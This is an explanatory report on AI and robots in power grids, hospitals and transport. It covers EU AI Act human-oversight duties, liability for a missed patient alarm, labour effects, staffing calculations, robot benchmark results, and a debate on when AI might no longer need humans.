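Much of the AI in a power company would not be high-risk under draft guidelines that the European Commission issued in May 2026, which McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) summarises. To be high-risk, a system must be a "safety component", it must help run one of the listed services, and the government must have designated its user as a critical entity. A program that looks for dangerous anomalies in a grid's load would qualify, but one that forecasts demand would not if other equipment handles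 safety, nor would patrol robots in a heating plant that can only detect problems. Because the user must be a designated entity, the same program could be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small local one.

In July 2026 the EU changed its definition of a safety component. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes software used only for efficiency, convenience or non-safety automation, but includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An AI dispatcher sold purely to cut costs could still black out a hospital with a bad switching plan. It should count as a safety component, because the text gives the danger test priority. However, the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) ties a safety function to the maker's intended purpose, which leaves room for dispute.

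The maker of a high-risk system must design it for human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a supervisor must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

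The Act requires the system's user to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't limit how many machines each supervisor oversees or require a person to approve every action. A utility could have one person watch 30 substations if that person could realistically notice a fault and step in. A grid can't simply halt, so the maker of its controller would have to supply a fallback.

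These duties can't ensure that supervisors will step in. Walter, an expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

The July amendments also postponed the duties. The dates in this table come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

| AI system | How the duties apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
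| Listed infrastructure uses | Directly | From 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside assessment | Directly, alongside device law | From 2 August 2028 |
| Robots and other machinery | Through the machinery regulation | The Commission must add the requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, trains and aircraft | Through each sector's own laws | No single date |

Infrastructure systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply. A private utility could install an AI controller in November 2027 and avoid the rules, but it might lose the exemption with the first major update.

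One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards, which give makers a recognised way to comply. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

Medical device makers wanted to follow only one set of rules. MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had received an exemption but medical devices had not. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. According to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025), a December 2025 proposal would go further and apply the Act to devices only through device law.

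Germany's TÜV association, whose members test products for safety, warned against that change in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Both sides have a financial interest, since device makers pay for assessments and testing companies earn fees from them. Gilbert, who has studied the proposal with lawyers close to the device industry, told Medical Device Network that the human oversight requirement is "completely needed" and should not be put on hold for long.

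### The United States and China

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, so the rules depend on the sector and the state. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises doctors if they can check the basis for its advice themselves. States license doctors and nurses and regulate local utilities.

On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The commission's concerns include invented answers, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. It plans to compare the companies' procedures with accepted standards for managing AI. Companies must also report twice a year, according to The News International's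 *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, said it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early. The order only opened an inquiry, though Walton calls it an audit, and it did not find any company at fault. The lists could still be useful. If they showed that several utilities relied on the same supplier, for example, the commission could ask how they would cope with a single failure that affected them all.

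China also regulates by sector. Its 2022 rules for online medical care forbid AI from standing in for a doctor or generating prescriptions automatically, so an online service like the one in Utah would be illegal. Chinese grid dispatchers need a certificate, as they do in North America. A 2022 regulation in Shenzhen makes the owner or manager of a driverless car responsible for accidents that happen when nobody is driving. They can recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the accident.

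### Who pays for a missed warning

Suppose a man is recovering from surgery in an EU hospital. At two in the morning his breathing slows and his oxygen level falls. The monitoring system raises no alarm, because a recent update makes it treat weak signals as a sign of a loose sensor. One nurse is supervising 30 patients from a central screen. By the time a colleague finds him at half past three, he has permanent brain damage. He claims €1 million.

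The patient would probably claim against the hospital first. In most European countries he would have to show that its care fell below a reasonable standard, and the hospital would normally pay for its employees' mistakes as well as its own. It might be at fault for using the system on patients it wasn't approved for, or for cutting the night shift without a backup for failed alarms. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the hospital must also follow the maker's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Act gives the patient no right to compensation, but a breach could help him prove negligence.

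The patient's claim against the maker would depend on when the monitor went on sale. The EU's new product liability directive covers products, including software and AI, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, the patient needs to prove that the monitor was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that the maker was careless.

A defect is hard to prove without seeing the code, so the court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the monitor was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The maker also remains responsible for updates under its control, so it can't avoid liability by showing that the monitor worked on the day of delivery. It owes the patient the same amount even if the hospital also made a mistake, although it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital later. A monitor sold earlier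 falls under a 1985 directive, and lawyers long disputed whether that directive covered software sold on its own.

If the maker bought the faulty signal filter from a software supplier, the supplier is liable too. The patient can claim the full €1 million from either company and leave them to divide the bill. The directive lets a small software company agree with the maker in advance that the maker won't try to recover the money from it.

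Responsibility is harder to trace if the filter was built on another company's AI model. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem. They argue that the AI Act assumes clearly separate roles, but AI agents make it harder for each company in the chain to know what the others know. The Act does require makers and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will share.

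The supervising nurse is the least likely to pay, but she could lose her licence or even be prosecuted. Suppose she dealt with 40 other alarms during those 90 minutes, at two minutes each. That would have left her ten minutes to look at 30 patients, or 20 seconds each. Nobody could have supervised them properly in that time, even though the hospital had named her as the supervisor.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a machine they could barely control. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that the software had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly and that Uber's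 safety procedures were inadequate. Elish's description therefore fits her only partly, since she could have watched the road.

Excusing every supervisor would go too far, because a nurse who silences a correct alarm without looking at the patient has made her own mistake. A fairer rule would hold supervisors responsible only for harm they had the information, time and authority to prevent. The hospital could write this rule into employment contracts before it cuts the night shift.

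In the United States, the patient's options would depend on the state and on how the device reached the market. The FDA's strictest form of approval blocks many lawsuits against makers. China's civil code lets a patient harmed by a defective device claim compensation from either the hospital or the maker.

### Unions, employers and the public

Nursing unions say that AI undermines nurses' expertise and could replace skilled staff, according to Digital Watch's *AI assistants automate nursing tasks to address burnout*. Nurses also complain of false alarms and inaccurate advice. In a 2024 survey by National Nurses United, a large American union, about 60 percent of some 2,300 nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Because the union ran the survey, critics of AI may have been more likely to respond.

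Hospitals reply that they can't find enough staff. The World Health Organization estimated that the world was short of 5.8 million nurses in 2023. Pepito notes that automation could also reduce nurses' injuries and give them more time with patients, but that remote or poorly funded hospitals may be unable to afford it. These hospitals often need help the most.

Unions argue that some nurses have left because of poor working conditions, so hospitals could fill more posts by improving those conditions. A hospital that says it is automating because of a staff shortage could test that claim by promising to use automation only to cover vacant posts. If the shortage is its real reason, it should give up little by making this promise.

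Transport unions have asked for laws that keep people on board. The Teamsters, who represent many American truck drivers, backed two California bills to require a person in large driverless trucks. The legislature passed them in 2023 and 2024, but the governor vetoed both, arguing that existing regulators could handle the risks.

Surveys suggest many members of the public are wary too. The Pew Research Center found in late 2022 that 60 percent of American adults would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. In a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, 61 percent of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. These opinions may have changed as more people used the technology. Pepito also cites studies in which some patients found robotic medicine carts impersonal and felt less emotional support.

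Individual consent is not enough for services that people can't opt out of. Someone who distrusts a robotaxi can take a bus, but a household can't choose a different power grid, and an unconscious patient can't choose a different ward. The operator of such a service could publish its safety case and planned staff cuts, hold a public hearing and let the regulator decide whether to approve the change. It should then publish how the service performs, so that the public can withdraw its support if the service gets worse.

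### Who gains and who loses

The savings from staff cuts are usually spread across many people, while the losses fall on a few. Suppose a grid company with a million customers cuts ten dispatchers who each earn the median wage of $105,080. If it passes on the whole saving, each customer gains about $1.05 a year. If the regulator leaves prices unchanged, the company's owners keep the money.

The dispatchers could lose much more than the pay for their notice period. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers shrank or closed. Six years later, they were still earning about a quarter less than they otherwise would have. For a dispatcher on the median wage, that would be about $26,000 a year. Others may gain from the change, such as line workers who no longer have to touch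 live wires.

Automation can shut young people out of a profession even if nobody is dismissed. Machines often take over the simpler tasks that beginners learn on, and employers can then cut trainee posts. The resulting staff shortage may take years to appear. Suppose a company has 30 dispatchers, and each year three retire and are replaced by three trainees who have finished five years of training. If the company stops hiring trainees, those already in training keep the number at 30 for five years, but it falls to 24 by the end of year seven. If the company then decides that 24 is the minimum and starts hiring again, the first new trainees qualify at the end of year 12, when only nine of those 24 dispatchers remain.

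The company could avoid this by continuing to train a few people each year, even if software does most of the work. According to Pepito, some hospitals train nurses on both manual and automated methods so that they learn the basic skills. Early-career nurses may need this most, because they tend to rely more on automated systems.

Several transport operators have negotiated the terms of automation with their staff. The Paris metro operator finished automating its busiest line in 2012, and moved the drivers to other lines or retrained them for other jobs. On the US East and Gulf coasts, a six-year contract that dockworkers approved in 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated port equipment. This contract protects the dockworkers' existing jobs, rather than only their employment as the Paris agreement did, but it gives up some of the possible savings.

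An older agreement, made at US West Coast ports in 1960, shared the savings directly with dockworkers. Employers promised about $29 million over five and a half years, and the union accepted new machines and smaller work gangs. The money paid for early retirement and a guaranteed minimum income, and the employers agreed not to lay off fully registered workers because of the machines. Newer workers without full registration did not get the same guarantees, although they had the most working years ahead of them.

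## Working out how many people would still be needed

Once an operator knows which tasks it can automate safely and legally, it can estimate how many people it will still need and how many more its suppliers will need.

### Adding up the work

An operator can estimate five quantities:

1. Direct work: the hours of inspection, repair or care that machines can't do or the law doesn't let them do.
2. Supervision: the number of people who must watch or help the machines at any moment.
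3. Standby cover: the number of people who must be able to reach a site in time, even if nothing happens.
4. Robot repair: the hours people spend mending and servicing the machines.
5. Supply: the extra labour at other companies that provide robots, parts, fuel and software.

To turn posts into jobs, the operator must allow for time off. If holidays, sickness and training take 26 days a year, someone on a 40-hour week works 1,872 hours a year, so one post staffed day and night takes about 4.7 people, instead of the 4.2 it would take if no one had time off.

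Suppose a grid company has 40 depots and keeps two people at each, day and night, so that a crew can reach any fault within an hour. Filling these 80 posts takes about 370 people. If robots leave the crews 200,000 hours of field work a year, the crews are busy 29 percent of the time. If better robots cut that to 20,000 hours, the crews are busy 3 percent of the time, but the company still needs all 370 people.

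The crews can do the direct work while they wait, provided they can drop it when an emergency comes in. The company should therefore count the larger of the direct work and the standby cover, not their sum.

Before it bought robots, this company had a million hours of field work a year, enough for 534 people. The table is based on the assumption that robots do 80 percent of this work and are as fast as people.

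| Part | Calculation | People, 40 depots | People, 20 depots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work | 200,000 hours, done by the standby crews | 0 extra | 0 extra |
| Standby cover | Two posts per depot | 374 | 187 |
| Supervision | About 110 robots running at once, 15 per supervisor, so 8 posts | 37 | 37 |
| Robot repair | 800,000 useful robot-hours, 41 per human hour | 10 | 10 |
| Supply | $12 million of extra purchases, one worker per $200,000 | 60 | 60 |
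| Total | | 481 | 294 |

With 40 depots, the robots do four-fifths of the work, but the number of people needed falls by only a tenth. Closing half the depots would reduce that number far more than better robots would. But each remaining depot would then cover twice the area, so a typical drive would be about 40 percent longer. The crews would also be busy 57 percent of the time, so they would often be out on a job when the next fault came in.

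The supply figure is the least certain. It should include the suppliers' own suppliers, such as the mine that produces the metal for a robot's motors, and few operators know who those are.

### When robots repair robots

The figure of 41 useful robot-hours per human hour comes from another calculation. Suppose each hour a robot runs causes 0.2 hours of repair work, and people do a tenth of that work while robots do the rest. Out of every 100 robot-hours, robots spend 18 repairing each other and 82 on useful work. People spend 2 hours on repairs, so each human hour supports 41 useful robot-hours. In general:

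useful robot-hours per human hour = (1 − r × (1 − h)) ÷ (r × h)

Here r is the hours of repair that each robot-hour causes, and h is the share of repairs that people do.

| Repair per robot-hour | People do a tenth | People do half | People do all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 hours | 91 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.2 hours | 41 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.4 hours | 16 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 hours | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

When robots need twice as much repair, the same useful work takes more than twice as many human repairers, because the robots also spend more of their time mending each other. If the grid company's robots needed 0.4 hours of repair instead of 0.2, it would need 27 human repairers instead of 10 and 28 percent more robot-hours. At 0.8 hours, it would need about 120 repairers and nearly three times as many robot-hours as at 0.2.

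Slow robots also reduce the useful work that each hour of human labour supports. If robots take three times as long as people to make each repair, they spend 54 of every 100 hours on repairs, and each human hour supports only 23 useful robot-hours.

A pilot project can easily miss the labour that robots create. Samuel Greengard, quoted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, describes Japanese care facilities where staff had to look after the robots as well as the patients. Their workload rose, and they typically stopped using the robots within days.

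### What general-purpose robots can do now

Most robots now used in infrastructure do one kind of job, such as photographing power lines or milking cows. To automate 80 percent of a field crew's work, a company would probably need general-purpose robots, which can switch between many tasks.

These robots improved quickly in 2026. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into robot movements. On Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots running the model picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96 percent success. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made, how long the trial lasted or how fast they worked, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

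A 96 percent success rate could be good enough for sorting brackets if someone is nearby to correct mistakes, but it would be poor for a longer job. A robot that succeeds at each step of a ten-step repair 96 percent of the time completes the whole repair only 66 percent of the time, unless it can notice and correct its own errors.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep its notes and code. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43.

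The results varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages around it. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack. No model got any laundry into a washing machine.

Real robots are improving as well. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier trials.

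Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over one year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. If that pace holds, Playground expects the best system to complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, in minutes and for about $12 each. At that price, a person paid $30 an hour would still be cheaper for any task they can finish in less than 24 minutes.

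Language models can be slow between commands, and *Robot-Use Agents* warns that they may be less reliable than established robot controllers where safety matters. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they direct a separate controller trained to handle movement. A utility could use the same arrangement, with a runtime monitor between the controller and the motors.

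### Hands, touch and wear

Robots still struggle with tasks that need dexterous hands. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports results for the previous version of DeepMind's model, on a humanoid with five-fingered hands. The robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92 percent of attempts but managed to screw one in in only 36 percent. It closed a ziplock bag in 40 percent and used a dustpan in 32 percent. Screwing a bulb in is probably harder because the robot has to line up the thread first. Many repairs likewise involve removing an old part and fitting a new one.

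The newer model did better on some tasks of this kind. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), it succeeded at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan 52 percent of the time and at closing a toolbox lid 93 percent of the time. The model it replaced had always failed to close the lid.

Engineers disagree about how much robots need a sense of touch. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that human skill depends on touch signals that today's sensors can't record, so robots have no data to learn from. But in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of robot tests says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. Cameras are less useful for jobs where a technician has to reach behind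 a panel and feel whether a connector has clicked into place.

There is much less evidence on how long humanoids last. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. Such a robot could still save labour, even if people did every repair. If it worked 140 hours a week and each repair took 7 hours of human labour, it would work 20 hours for each hour people spent repairing it. The cost of parts could be a bigger obstacle, since a $1,400 motor every week would add $10 to the cost of each hour the robot works.

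### What happened in the pandemic

In 2020, COVID-19 gave many employers a sudden reason to keep people away from their workplaces. In *Applications of Robots for COVID-19 Response*, Murphy, Gandudi and Adams (2020) found 203 uses of robots in 33 countries between March and July. People controlled the robot remotely in 105 of these uses, 74 were automated, and in the other 24 the robot did only part of the job by itself.

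| Work | What robots or remote staff did | What people still did on site |
|---|---|---|
| Examining patients | Doctors and nurses saw patients through remote-controlled robots (16 uses) | Nearly all treatment that involved touching the patient |
| Disinfecting hospitals | Robots treated rooms, mostly with ultraviolet light (13 uses) | Wheeled some robots in, wiped surfaces they had missed |
| Delivering medicines and meals | Carts drove themselves through hospitals (11 uses) | Took trays to patients too weak to fetch them |
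| Warehouse work | Robots helped in a few warehouses (5 uses) | Most packing and distribution |
| Farming | One reported use | Nearly everything |

These counts come from press reports, social media and scientific papers found through English-language searches. They don't measure how many hours the robots worked, and an unusual robot may have received more attention than hundreds of ordinary ones. But Murphy and colleagues concluded that robots "protect, not replace, healthcare and public safety workers". In about half of the kinds of work where people used teleoperation, such as visiting patients by video, the purpose was to let a person be present remotely.

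Hager, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write in *Workshop Final Report* that packing plants, distribution centres and refuse collection could do very little work remotely. These industries mostly kept people at work by using masks, distancing and extra cleaning. Some hospital equipment was also hard to operate from outside the room. An older infusion pump usually has no network connection, so a robot would have to read its screen and press its buttons.

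Barfoot, Burgner-Kahrs and colleagues (2020) found in *Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* that the robots that spread fastest during the pandemic were those already in wide use. They expected newly designed machines, such as robots that take throat swabs, to arrive too late. Robots are much more capable now, but better AI doesn't solve this problem. An operator that wants robots to cover for sick staff has to install them, and train people to use them, before an epidemic starts.

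### Could AI and robots manage without anyone?

If residual labour fell to zero everywhere, including at every supplier, the result would be what Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, calls self-sufficient AI. By her definition, the AI systems and their robots could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. To do this, they would have to run power stations, mine quartz, make chips and build more robots.

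Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree about when AI will no longer need people. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) suggests that self-sufficiency could take more than a century without human help. The estimate is weak evidence because it comes from asking language models to rate the difficulty of 21 technologies on a five-point scale.

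Part of the dispute is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the thousands of specialists who knew which settings prevent which fault on a particular machine would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this work because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn the rest by reading and experimenting.

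AI systems could have little time to learn these jobs, because their chips wear out. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, estimates that an AI chip lasts about five to seven years. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half would wear out within three years without replacements. AI systems might gain time by using their chips less or making simpler ones. Experimenting would also be slower on real equipment than in software, since a robot that destroys a large transformer may wait months for another. Cotra's case is therefore much stronger if AI learns these jobs while the specialists are still there to correct it.

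Lee's point about dispersed work is harder to answer. A robot may do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be there for the other 1 percent, as at the grid company's depots. If AI depended on 10,000 mines, factories and substations, and each needed one person day and night, they would take about 47,000 people. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people could be enough, but each thousand could cover only about 214 such posts. Some sites could wait for a travelling crew. The rest would need people until general-purpose robots could do everything there, as Cotra expects they will.

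Scaling up production may also take longer than ten years. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra notes that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and would extrapolate the trend if production of good ones doubled every year. Starting from 10,000 a year, annual doubling would produce a total of about 10 million robots in ten years and pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. If production tripled every year, the total would reach 100 million in about nine years. It would take longer to have that many working robots if they wore out quickly.

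Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates from US industry data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This estimate applies once robots can do all the work, so it doesn't show how long building such an economy would take. Lee points out that sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well six years ago and still aren't everywhere, partly because the business wasn't very profitable.

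Companies have a strong incentive to automate chip factories if doing so lets them build more factories, since AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can supply. Lee doubts that routine labour is the bottleneck, because factories have probably automated most of it already. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest.

Standby cover complicates that expectation. Suppose a site needs one person present day and night, which takes between four and five employees at $60,000 a year each. Cutting the human share of the work from 5 percent to 1 percent saves almost nothing, because someone must still be there, but automating the last task saves about $280,000 a year. Companies may therefore leave the last few tasks to people for a long time, then automate them all quickly once a robot can do every one.

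Cotra argues that robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies. The robot results of autumn 2026 support her, because better models have since got much more out of existing machines. The results help little in judging Lee's doubts about durability and repair cost, because the tests measured whether a robot finished a task but not how long it ran before breaking.

### Unskilled people directed by AI

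Cotra also suggests a weaker milestone, in which people without specialist training wear cameras and earpieces and AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people completely. But he expects it to need tens of millions of people, while Cotra suggests a thousand might be enough.

This arrangement would affect who the grid company keeps on standby more than how many people it keeps. If its safety rules required two people for live work, each depot would still need two, but the company could recruit them more easily and train them faster. If each depot also had to keep a line worker and a robot mechanic on duty, AI guidance might let the same two people do all the work.

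Instructions from an AI can't replace all of a technician's skill. AI Impacts points out that most people have hands that could do almost any job, yet still find particular skills hard to learn. Someone who has never stripped a live cable may understand every instruction and still cut too deep. The connection to the AI could also fail in the blackout the crew has come to repair, unless the AI runs on equipment in the truck.

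The company could test this at a training ground by giving new recruits with earpieces and experienced technicians the same 50 faults to repair, then comparing their repair times and dangerous mistakes. In ten of the tests, it should cut the earpiece connection halfway through the job.
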